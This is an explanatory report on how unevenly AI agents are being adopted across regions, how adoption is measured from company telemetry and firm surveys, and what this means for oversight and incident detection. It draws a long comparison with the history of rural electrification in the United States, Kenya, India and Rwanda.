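# Uneven adoption of AI agents across regions and its effects on oversight and harm

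## What AI agents are and how their adoption is described

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or payments, with limited human input. Agents became ordinary consumer products in 2025, and people have adopted them unevenly. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the search company Perplexity, and found more agent users per head in richer and better-educated countries. Earlier technologies also spread unevenly. Electricity, for example, took over thirty years to reach farm households after cities had it (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). Late adoption of agents also delays a population's part in improving them, because developers find agents' faults and improve their behaviour partly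 through the people who use them.

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare the current definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the language model itself to direct the process and the use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model at each stage and files a form at the end would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

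The number of users counted depends on the definition of an agent. Yang and colleagues call a request agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts on an outside application such as email; a web search doesn't qualify, because it changes nothing. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classify by product instead, treating OpenAI's Codex (a tool for coding and office work) as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational. They acknowledge that this division is imprecise. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT used an outside tool, while only 60.3% of exchanges with Codex did. Adoption figures from the two studies therefore measure different things.

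### One task, done by a chatbot and by an agent

A driver whose licence expires next month asks a chatbot how to renew it. The chatbot gives her the name of the form, the fee and a link, and she does the rest herself. If the fee is wrong, she sees the right one on the licensing website and loses only a minute.

A driver using an agent types "renew my driving licence", and the agent opens the website, logs in with credentials she has supplied, fills in the form from her files, pays the fee and saves the receipt. Yang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and revises the plan. If the site rejects her old photograph, the agent has to detect this and ask her for a new one. If it picks the wrong class of licence, the error enters the state's register and the money leaves her account before she has seen anything.

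Some governments already offer services of this sort. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a function called AutoGov that renews licences and pays utility bills in the background once a resident has set preferences. The announcement is evidence mainly of what the service is meant to do. Ukraine's state assistant, Diia.AI, acts as an agent for some tasks and more like a chatbot for others. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), it generates a residency certificate on request, but for a traffic fine it sends a notification and a payment link, and the citizen pays.

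### What an agent needs that a chatbot does not

A chatbot needs a connection for a few seconds at a time. An agent that runs in the user's own browser needs one that holds for the whole task. Suppose the renewal takes 20 page loads and any dropped load ends the session. If each load succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes 82% of renewals; at 95% it finishes 36%. (An agent that runs on its developer's servers suffers less, since the user's connection matters only at the start and when the agent needs an answer.)

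An agent also needs accounts to act through. For example, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), ChatGPT can reach a person's Google Drive files only if that person switches on the Drive tool, or supplies login details or access tokens for another tool. Diia.AI works only after the citizen has logged in to the state portal, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, so a person without a digital identity cannot use it. Similarly, a driver who pays official fees in cash at a counter has no payment account for an agent to use. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agentic Inequality* that access to a model is not the same as access to a working agent, and that software platforms and financial institutions act as gatekeepers between the two.

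Using agents also requires a person able to check the result, and this need is the easiest to overlook. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks and weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. They estimate that agents could take on 35.2% of the world's working time at least in part, but only 2.5% in full. For more than nine-tenths of the delegable work, someone must still do an essential step or review the agent's output. The ratings concern technical feasibility, and they agreed well with a blind human rating of 300 tasks.

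Users don't always have the skill to check an agent's work. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over from the agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. Johnston and colleagues found that groups with the same product available used it to very different extents, and attribute this to working conditions such as access to files, staff skills and review processes. That is plausible, though people on business plans differ from people on personal plans in many other ways.

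### Access, adoption, intensity of use and delegation

These four words describe different things, and a forecast has to say which one it is about.

A person has access to an agent, whether or not she uses it, if the service is sold where she lives, she can afford it, it works in a language she reads, and she has the accounts it needs. Telecommunications researchers make a related distinction between a coverage gap (people a network does not reach) and a usage gap (people it reaches who do not use it).

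Adoption is the share of a population that has used a technology in a stated period. The figure depends on the length of that period and on how much use counts as adoption. Yang and colleagues count anyone who made at least one agentic request in fifteen weeks, while Johnston and colleagues count people active in the past 28 days.

Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology and for how many kinds of task. It can differ greatly from adoption. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT and Codex users on personal plans had used Codex in a 28-day period, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the group's output, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Yang and colleagues found that Comet's earliest users were twice as likely to adopt the agent as its latest users and made nine times as many requests. Some of that ninefold gap arose because the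 earliest group had fifteen weeks to make requests and the latest had under three.

Delegation means handing a whole task to the AI instead of working through it together. Diia.AI shows that people can use an assistant without often delegating to it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used it and had ordered just over 6,000 certificates through it, or about three for every hundred users. Diia.AI still offered few documents, so the figure reflects limited supply as much as users' level of trust.

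Countries that use AI more do not necessarily delegate more to it. Appel and colleagues compare places with a usage index, which divides a place's share of a product's use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 8% of that population and 2% of the use scores 0.25, and a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. In conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, users in low-scoring countries handed over complete tasks more often than users in high-scoring ones, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. Chatbot conversations are only a proxy for agent use, but the result is a reason not to treat low adoption as a sign of cautious use. Summaries of such data often contrast the Global North (richer economies) with the Global South (poorer economies), but sources differ on which economies belong to each group.

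Two invented regions, each with a million adults, show how the measures can part company over two years.

| | Region A, year 1 | Region B, year 1 | Region A, year 3 | Region B, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (share of adults) | 90% | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| Adoption (share of adults, past month) | 20% | 5% | 45% | 35% |
| Intensity (tasks per adopter per month) | 10 | 6 | 60 | 8 |
| Delegation (share of tasks handed over whole) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

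The access gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 15, and the adoption gap from 15 to 10. By these measures, region B is catching up, but the gap in intensity grows from 4 tasks a month to 52. Region B's share of all users rises from 20% to 44%, while its share of all tasks falls from 13% to 9%. A developer who learns from logged tasks therefore gets a smaller proportion of their data from region B than before. People in region B also delegate half their tasks in full, which gives them fewer chances to catch a mistake partway through.

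### The S-shaped adoption curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows slowly while the product is expensive, awkward to use and unfamiliar, and speeds up as prices fall and people copy their neighbours and colleagues. It then levels off because the remaining non-users are the hardest to reach or the least interested.

OpenAI's own staff went through the whole adoption curve in about half a year. Johnston and colleagues report that in January 2026 Codex accounted for almost none of the AI output of functions such as legal and recruiting. Its share was about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, and by June it was above 90% in almost all departments. These figures are shares of output, not of people. OpenAI also makes the product, trains its workers to use it and sets no limit on their usage, so few other populations will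 adopt it this fast.

```
share of adults who have used it

80% |                    . . . . . . . . . . . . .  region A
    |                 .
60% |               .                  . . . . . .  region B
    |              .                .
40% |             .<---- lag ---->.
    |            .               .
20% |          .               .
    |       .               .
 0% |. . . . . . . . . . .
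    +---------------------------------------------- time
```

The adoption ceiling is the level at which a curve stops rising, which in the sketch is 80% for region A and 60% for region B. The adoption lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, which shows how much later one population reaches a given level than the other. Sharp and colleagues observe that some people and organisations decline to use agents for ethical or practical reasons, so a low ceiling does not always indicate a barrier to adoption.

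Forecasters often mistake the percentage-point gap in adoption between two populations for the time lag between them. Suppose two populations follow identical adoption curves, with the follower exactly two years behind. When the leader is at 12%, the follower is at 2%, a gap of 10 points. Three years later they are at 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points, and three years after that they are at 98% and 88%, a gap of 10 points again. An analyst who looked only at the first three years would report a widening divide, and one who looked only at the last three would report convergence, even though the lag was two years throughout.

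### Oversight, incidents and feedback

Oversight is the ability of users, developers and authorities to see what an agent does and to correct it. The driver has some oversight if the agent stops and asks before it pays. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement a human in the loop. Automation bias, which the report defines as reliance on automated systems without enough scrutiny, undermines it. A driver who clicks "approve" without reading has no oversight, even though the agent asked. Developers see agents mainly through telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. They lose that view with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it privately.

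An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. If an agent selects the wrong class of licence for a driver, that is an incident whether the agent buys the licence or the driver spots the mistake on the payment page. Most failures leave no public trace, so the detection rate matters. It is the share of failures that somebody notices and that reach a record others can use. If users notice 300 failures out of 1,000 and 60 of those reach such a record, the detection rate is 6%. A region with few entries in an incident database may have few failures or a low detection rate, and it is impossible to tell which from the database alone.

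Preference data are judgements about which of two AI outputs is better, and they are used to train models. For an agent, the outputs may be two complete attempts at the renewal, one that paused before paying and one that did not. Someone who pays online every day may prefer the quicker attempt, while someone who has spent weeks recovering a mistaken charge may prefer the one that paused. Training on these judgements shifts the agent towards the preferences of whichever group supplied more of them.

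Who adopts agents largely determines who is exposed to their failures, and so who is best placed to notice them. Heavy users also supply much of the telemetry and many of the judgements used in training, so the next version suits their tasks and preferences. Regulators mostly learn of problems that someone has noticed, recorded and reported to them. People who don't use agents can also be exposed to their failures. For example, a landlord's agent may reject an application from a tenant who has never used one, and that tenant has no log to consult and no approval step at which to object.

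## Measuring who uses AI and AI agents today

No organisation publishes a count of AI agent users for every country. A forecaster has to build one from estimates of generative AI use (any product that produces text, code or images on request), individual companies' records, and surveys of firms. These sources cover different people over different periods. Most also count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same way as someone whose agent books a flight.

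### Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use

Microsoft publishes the broadest measure, which its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reported period. Microsoft adjusts anonymised telemetry for each country's operating system and device mix, internet penetration and population. The September 2026 edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

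As a simplified example of the adjustment, suppose 40% of the computer users Microsoft can observe in a country use an AI product, and 60% of the population is online. If everyone online uses AI at the same rate as the observed users, adoption is 40% of 60%, or 24% of the population. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from assuming that the rates are the same.

The first two rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the third comes from the company's first-quarter report. The last row comes from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์'s (2026) account of the second-quarter report. The final two columns are derived from the others.

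| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. The ratio between the two has hardly changed, because adoption grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole series. Neither the percentage-point gap nor the ratio measures how long the South takes to reach the North's level of adoption, so forecasters have to estimate that lag separately.

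The same table can be used to estimate roughly where AI users live. Adoption is 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, and the world average is 18.8%, so the North must hold about a fifth of the working-age population. The South therefore has about two-thirds of the world's AI users, though it may not account for most of the use.

Rankings of the countries where AI adoption is growing fastest depend heavily on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft ranked countries by percentage points gained, and all of the top ten were high-income economies. A few months later, Microsoft ranked them by percentage growth since the first half of 2025, and twelve of the top fifteen were in Asia, including Laos, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan. Thailand came second on that list, with growth of 36%, but its adoption rate was only 12.4%.

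Press accounts of Microsoft's second-quarter report disagree about the AI adoption rate in the United Arab Emirates, which is the highest in the world. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, while the Thai agency อินโฟเควสท์ and the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد's *مايكروسوفت* (2026) both give 73.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because 70.1% is the figure Microsoft published for the first quarter. A rise to 73.3% would be a gain of 3.2 points, which is consistent with อินโฟเควสท์'s report that South Korea made the largest gain, at 3.5 points.

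The United States ranks only 21st in AI adoption, at 33.0%, although American companies make most of the leading products. In May 2026 Microsoft reported that American adoption was growing steadily but was still unevenly spread within the country, so a forecast that treats it as one population would miss these differences.

Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data for their own estimate, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Identical figures for two such neighbours therefore give no information about either country. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's list of the fifteen fastest growers includes Iran and Russia without marking their figures any differently from South Korea's.

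Microsoft estimated AI use partly from internet penetration, so a correlation between the two isn't independent evidence that one causes the other. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.1% of people in the North were online and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by those shares gives 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. Differences in internet access may well explain much of the divide, but this calculation can't establish that.

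### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic's usage index, defined earlier, is narrower but includes more detail about what people do. In the data Appel and colleagues published in September 2025, India accounted for 7.2% of use and about 27% of the working-age population of the countries compared, so its index is 7.2 ÷ 27, or about 0.27.

India's index depends on which countries are compared. India has only about 19% of the world's working-age population, but its share here is higher because the comparison leaves out China and other places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. If those countries were included, India's index would be nearer 0.38, with no change in Indians' behaviour.

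Across countries the index ran from about 0.2 in Nigeria to 7.0 in Israel, a far wider range than in Microsoft's data. Part of the reason is that the index counts conversations and Microsoft counts people. A country's index is roughly the product of three ratios, each relative to the average country:

usage index ≈ relative adoption of AI × Claude's relative popularity among AI users × relative number of conversations per Claude user

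Microsoft's figures can be used to estimate the first ratio, because dividing a country's adoption rate by the world rate gives the same kind of index. The other two ratios account for the rest.

| Country | Microsoft adoption rate, second half of 2025 | Relative to world rate (16.3%) | Claude usage index, August 2025 | Left for popularity and intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 36.1% | 2.2 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
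| Singapore | 60.9% | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| United States | 28.3% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The last column is approximate because the two companies compare different sets of countries, but it shows why the index is a poor guide to how many people use AI. Israel's score is more than one and a half times Singapore's, yet a much larger share of people in Singapore use AI. Israelis who use AI may favour Claude, perhaps because many of them write software, or they may each use it more. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for agents.

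### Direct evidence on agents

The most direct evidence on agent users by country still comes from Yang and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions. They found that Comet had more agent users per head in richer and better-educated countries. People in digital technology, academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship were also more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively.

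The study's design leaves unclear how much of the pattern across countries is specific to agents. Comet was a desktop program during the study. When it launched in July 2025, Perplexity offered it mainly to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan, and it became free to everyone only about three weeks before the study period ended. The need for a desktop computer and the price would both have reduced use in poorer countries, whatever people there thought of agents.

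The number of agent users per head depends on how many people install the Comet browser and what share of them use its agent. Suppose country A has 1,000 Comet users per million people and country B has 100, and 40% of them use the agent in both. Country A then has 400 agent users per million and country B has 40, entirely because more people use Comet in country A. The share of Comet users who try the agent is a better measure of willingness to use agents. However, Comet's few users in a poor country are probably richer and more technical than the people around them, so their behaviour may be a weak guide to how the next million users will act.

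GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, can identify some of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that involve AI agents. Microsoft counted 83,000 of them in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. The company cautions that the count captures only a fraction of AI-assisted work.

The figure counts output, and one developer running a team of agents can generate hundreds of pull requests, so it can't show how many people took up agents, or where. It does show how much the broad measures miss. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of the world's working-age population using generative AI rose from 15.1% to 17.8%, an increase of less than a fifth. Someone who moved from asking a chatbot for code to handing an agent the whole project didn't raise that share, because she was already counted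 as a user.

Johnston and colleagues' data on OpenAI's products capture this kind of shift better because they track one set of customers across a conversational product and an agentic one. Like the Comet data, though, they cover only one company's customers.

### Surveys of firms

Unlike company data, official surveys cover firms that use any AI product or none, because statisticians choose whom to ask. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found 20.2% across its members with data, up from 14.2%. These surveys provide little information about the Global South.

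Survey results can also differ sharply from telemetry. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42.0% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 8.4% of Polish firms. Microsoft estimated from telemetry that 28.7% of Denmark's population and 28.5% of Poland's used AI in the second half of that year.

Both results can be true. Eurostat asks whether a firm uses any of several technologies, including image recognition and machine learning, so a factory with a camera that spots faulty parts counts even if nobody there has opened a chatbot. Conversely, a Polish accountant who uses a chatbot on her own account appears in Microsoft's data, while her employer may truthfully answer no. Firms with fewer than ten employees are outside the survey altogether. A forecaster interested in companies deploying agents on their customers should give more weight to Eurostat, and one interested in people using agents at home should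 give more to Microsoft. (Yang and colleagues classed 55% of agent requests in Comet as personal, so the second group is not small.)

The wording of a survey question can affect the measured rate of AI use as much as a year or two of growth. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Appel and colleagues cite its finding that the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Late in 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI used in any business function, and the reported rate rose to about 17%. If an analyst joined the two series, most of the apparent surge in adoption would come from the change in the question.

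Headline figures of this kind don't separate agents from other AI. They also count a firm where one employee uses AI the same as a firm where everybody does, so they measure how many firms use AI but not how much each firm uses it.

### Where the figures go wrong

Microsoft corrects for the mix of devices people use, but the correction requires an assumption about phone-only users, whom it observes poorly. In the earlier example, 40% of observed computer users use AI and 60% of the population is online. Suppose that only 30% of those online have a computer, and that phone-only users are half as likely to use AI. Adoption is then 26% among internet users and 16% across the population, compared with 24% of the population if both groups used AI at the same rate. If phone-only users instead use AI more than computer users do, assuming equal rates makes the estimate too low. The error is likely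 to be largest in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

Companies usually infer users' locations from their network addresses, which can place traffic in the wrong country. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's address with that of a server elsewhere, so a person in a country where a product is unavailable may appear to be in Singapore. Automated or fraudulent accounts also appear in the wrong country, on a larger scale. Anthropic excluded the Seychelles from its country comparison because so much of the traffic recorded there was abusive.

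Rerouted traffic especially distorts the scores of small countries. The Seychelles has roughly 90,000 people of working age, so its proportional share of a million sampled conversations would be about 25. A hundred conversations routed through one server there would give it an index of 4, close to Singapore's real score. The same hundred conversations would not visibly change India's index.

A company's records show little or no use in countries where it does not sell its product, which readers can easily mistake for little use of AI overall. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot, holds 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

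Suppose 10% of people in a country use AI, each with one product, and 56% of them use DeepSeek. A measure that covers every product except DeepSeek will show adoption of 4.4%. If total adoption then grows to 12% while DeepSeek's share of users rises to 70%, the same measure will fall to 3.6%, and someone relying on it would forecast a decline in AI use even though use was growing.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so people can run private copies that leave no record with the company. Market shares based on visits to its website or app omit this use. Download counts don't measure it either, because one copy might serve a whole ministry and another might never be run. Private use could be substantial where people can't pay for foreign services or where governments want to keep data in the country. No current source gives a credible figure for it by country, so an honest forecast would give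 a range.

**Mistakes in published summaries.** A chart in Microsoft's report labels South Korea's growth between the first and second halves of 2025 as 81.4%. The text beside it dates that growth from October 2024, and the country's rates for the two halves, 25.9% and 30.7%, imply growth of 19%. The first-quarter report describes Japan's gain of 3.4 percentage points as more than three times as fast as the global average, but the global gain in its own table is 1.5 points, which makes Japan's about 2.3 times as fast. Forecasters should recalculate any growth rate before using it.

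Microsoft's series switches from half-year to quarterly periods, which may also affect comparisons over time. If the company counts everyone who used AI at any point in a period, a quarter will include fewer occasional users than a half-year, and the switch would have hidden some growth in early 2026. If it averages monthly figures, as in its chart for Japan, the switch matters much less.

### Combining the sources

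Suppose a ministry in a middle-income country wants to know what share of people aged 15 to 64 used an AI agent in the past month. The figures here are invented unless a source is named.

1. Write down the population, the period and what counts as an agent. Here a request counts if the AI acted on a website, file or account.
2. Start from the broadest estimate of generative AI use, say 16%, and check that it is the country's own figure and not a regional average.
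3. Widen it for the errors that apply locally. Heavy phone use could push the true figure down, while uncounted open-weight models could push it up. A range of 12% to 20% might be fair.
4. Estimate what share of AI users use agents. Johnston and colleagues' figure for Codex, under 1% of personal users, covers a single product, and people have others. A range of 1% to 10% reflects how little anyone knows.
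5. Multiply the low ends together and the high ends together. The result is 0.12% to 2%.
6. Compare the result with a source built in a different way, such as a firm survey or a bank's records of payments to agent services. If they conflict, look for a difference in definition before changing the estimate. Averaging a share of firms with a share of people gives a number that describes neither.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from step 4, where the high end is ten times the low end, compared with less than twice in step 3. A modest survey of agent use would narrow the range, while more work on the broad adoption rate would barely change it. If the ministry asked 2,000 randomly chosen people whether an AI had acted for them in the past month, and 20 said yes, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%.

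## What rural electrification shows about late adopters

Data on consumer agents cover less than two years, which is too short to show how late adopters catch up. The electrification of American farms is a complete example of this. In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) report that the share of non-farm households with electricity rose from 5% in 1900 to 85% in 1930, when fewer than 10% of farms had it.

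### How farms fell behind and caught up

The U.S. Department of Agriculture found that 3.2% of farms had power from a central station in 1925, 10.9% in 1935 and 41.9% at the start of 1944. *Rural Lines—USA*, a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that financed much of the work, reports that the share had passed 78% by June 1949. NRECA, the trade association of the rural electricity cooperatives, puts it above 90% by 1953.

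How far farms lagged behind non-farm households depends on the level of adoption at which the lag is measured. Non-farm households were at 5% in 1900 and farms reached that level in about 1927, a lag of 27 years. Non-farm households reached 85% in 1930 and farms in about 1951, a lag of 21 years. Appel and colleagues give a longer lag of "over thirty years", apparently because they count from about 1930, when electrification of the cities was complete, to about 1960, when the last farms were connected.

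Simple extrapolation would have badly underestimated later adoption. Between 1925 and 1935 farm adoption grew by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which would have taken it to only 22% by mid-1949. The historical series shows a jump from 26.2% to 33.9% during 1940, but part of that jump comes from a change in the department's estimate of the total number of farms, from about 6.8 million to 6.1 million, between the two entries. Using the later total for both years, the rise is from 29.3% to 33.9%.

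Power companies stayed out of the countryside mainly because of the cost per customer. In 1925, a mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city and three in the country, according to a trade magazine that Lewis and Severnini quote. Rural lines cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile before 1935, or roughly $500 to $670 per farm at three farms a mile. At the same price per mile, a city line would have cost $7.50 to $40 per customer. When the industry's association tried supplying 359 rural families, it lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

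Companies therefore chose the farms that would be profitable to serve. According to NRECA, they built lines along the main highways out of cities and in places with heavy demand, such as irrigated land in California. In areas of general farming, lines rarely went more than a mile or two beyond a town. In 1935, when 89% of farms had no central supply, a committee of utilities told the government that very few farms needing electricity for major operations lacked it. The committee also argued that farmers' real difficulty was paying for wiring and appliances, a claim that later evidence partly supports.

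President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and it soon became a lending agency. Few power companies applied for its loans, and those that did proposed rates that its first head, Morris Cooke, thought too high. The first four loans went to three cooperatives and a municipality. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 gave non-profit borrowers preference and allowed them 25 years to repay, at an interest rate tied to what the government paid on its own borrowing.

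A cooperative belonged to the people it supplied. Joining cost $5, or almost $100 in 2020 dollars according to the Richmond Fed, and organisers who signed up three members a mile could expect a loan. By 1939, Rural Electrification Administration engineers had cut the cost of a line to under $825 a mile, partly by using stronger wire that needed 18 poles a mile instead of about 30. At three farms a mile, that came to less than $275 per farm.

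Cheaper credit then made it possible to extend lines to more remote farms. In 1944 Congress set interest on the loans at 2% and extended repayment to 35 years. For a line costing $825 a mile with three farms per mile, this cut each farm's share of the repayment from about $16 a year, at 3% over 25 years, to $11. If each farm still paid $16, about two farms per mile could cover the repayments.

In practice, nobody was obliged to connect every remote farm that asked for electricity. Early cooperatives had loans to repay, so they also left people out. One Georgia farmer, told that a line to his house would cost $165, spent $50 moving the house instead.

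The REA's remedy was area coverage, in which a cooperative planned one system for a whole district so that its denser parts helped pay for the rest. Suppose a district has five miles of road with five farms a mile and five miles with one farm a mile. Together they average three farms a mile, enough to qualify for a loan. If a power company takes the dense half first, the other half can't pay for itself. Some companies did this deliberately, rushing to build "spite lines" through the best part of a cooperative's planned area.

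### What electricity changed on American farms

Lewis and Severnini measured how far each of 2,162 rural counties was from the nearest large power plant as new plants opened between 1930 and 1960. They used distance because comparing electrified counties with others would be misleading if richer places got power first. Builders chose sites mainly for cost and to supply cities, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so a new plant nearby made electricity easier to get for reasons that had little to do with local farms.

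In the short run, electricity raised the value of farmland and houses and slowed the movement of people out of farming, but it had little effect on local incomes. Lewis and Severnini estimate from the land values that the average household would have given up 24% of its annual income for access. They attribute 60% of the benefit to better homes and the rest to more productive farms. They also estimate that lines were worth building even with fewer than four farms per mile.

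The 24% estimate is less certain than the finding that electricity was valuable. A power plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point and farmland values by just under half a percent. The estimate scales up these small changes to a farm going from no electricity to full service, so a modest error in either one would change it substantially.

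Lewis and Severnini also found that by 2000, counties that gained access to electricity mainly in the 1930s had 15% more people and 18% more jobs than similar counties that gained it in the 1940s and 1950s. Some of this growth probably came at the expense of other counties, as suburbs formed where power had arrived first. Still, a lag can affect where people and businesses settle for decades after adoption has evened out.

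### Experiments in Kenya and India

In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) tested demand for electricity connections in 150 rural Kenyan communities. About 95% of households there had no connection, although all of them lived within 600 metres of a transformer. The researchers randomly assigned communities to different connection prices and gave households that received a discount eight weeks to accept.

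| Price of a connection | Discount | Households that connected |
|---|---|---|
| $398 | None | 1.3% |
| $284 | 29% | 7.1% |
| $171 | 57% | 23.7% |
| Free | 100% | Nearly all |

Kenya's energy ministry had predicted that many more households would connect at a price of $171 than did. Households valued a connection at about $147 on average, judging by what they would pay. Each connection cost $1,226 to supply in the project and would have cost about $739 if every household in a community had joined.

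Free connections also changed less than supporters hoped. The researchers surveyed households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found that electricity had added only about $2 to their monthly spending on power. Connected households were more likely to own a television or an iron and reported somewhat greater satisfaction with life, but the researchers detected no improvement in their assets, consumption, health or children's test scores.

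*Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) provides evidence on a much larger scale, from a national programme in India whose first phase covered only villages with a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Villages just above and just below that line are otherwise similar, so the programme probably explains any difference between them. The programme brought commercial power to one in 13 eligible villages that had lacked it, and the study rules out an average rise in spending per person of more than 2%.

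That 2% is a limit on the effect of being eligible, and most eligible villages gained little or no new access. To estimate the effect of electricity itself, Burlig and Preonas scaled up the results and also compared districts that received money earlier with those that received it later. They estimated that full electrification has an annual return of 0% in a village of 300 people, 13% in one of 1,000 and 33% in one of 2,000. The figure for large villages is very uncertain, since the underlying estimate is compatible with a tripling of spending per person, but the pattern fits their finding that businesses grew only in larger villages.

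Evidence from Rwanda makes it less likely that the benefits of electrification just need more time, at least over a decade. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Nearly half the households had still not connected, and consumption had not grown. Even among households directly under the lines, barely more than 80% had electricity.

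### Why connection alone changed so little

Electricity is of little use to a household that can't afford appliances. Lewis and Severnini suggest that American farms benefited more because federal programmes made it easy to borrow for wiring and appliances. That is plausible, but the U.S. Department of Agriculture reported in 1945 that loans for these purchases made up under 3% of Rural Electrification Administration lending and that most consumers had paid cash or borrowed privately. Other federal programmes may have supported some of the private loans. American farmers were also much richer than Kenyan ones. Cooke cited a survey of the Mississippi Valley that found seven farms with a car for every one with electricity.

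Even in the United States, people used their new electricity for only a few things at first. The department estimated that in 1943, 90% of electrified farms had a radio and 85% had an electric iron, but only 20% had an electric motor and 10% a milking machine. The REA had expected that it would need to teach people how to use electricity. In 1938 it began touring with a tent that seated 1,000, where its staff demonstrated stoves, motors and heated chicken brooders.

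Appliances help explain why forecasts of electricity demand have been too low in some cases and too high in others. In a Minnesota trial in the 1920s, eight farms had free use of household appliances and farm machines, and they used 50% more electricity than experts had predicted. The Kenyan households received free basic wiring but no appliances, and those that connected used very little electricity.

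Lack of ready cash explains part of the low take-up in Kenya. When Lee and colleagues asked people whether they would pay $171 for a connection, 57.6% said yes. When the question required payment within six weeks, the share fell to 27.2%, close to the 23.7% who actually paid. But a shortage of cash for the connection can't explain why people who got one free used so little power.

The service was also slow and unreliable. Households waited 188 days on average for power after submitting their paperwork, and 19% of the transformers failed for long periods, typically about four months. Lee and colleagues estimate that mass electrification could be worth its cost if incomes grew, credit improved and the utility eliminated delays, breakdowns and waste, but that no single one of these changes would be enough.

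The American and Kenyan results conflict less than they first appear to, because neither study found a clear short-run gain in income. They differ mainly in how much the service was worth to the people who received it, which depends heavily on what else those people owned.

### Who checked the new lines

There is little evidence about who inspected house wiring or counted accidents on newly connected American farms, but more about who supervised the suppliers. NRECA's *Getting a Legal Foothold* recounts that REA lawyers argued that customers needed no protection from a non-profit supplier and that regulation would slow construction. The model law they drafted for the states in 1937 exempted cooperatives from state utility commissions. Cooperatives under such a law answered mainly to their members and their lender, though someone may still have inspected the wiring.

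Suppliers still carry much of this responsibility. US federal regulations make utilities that borrow from the REA's successor responsible for ensuring that their systems meet the national electrical safety code.

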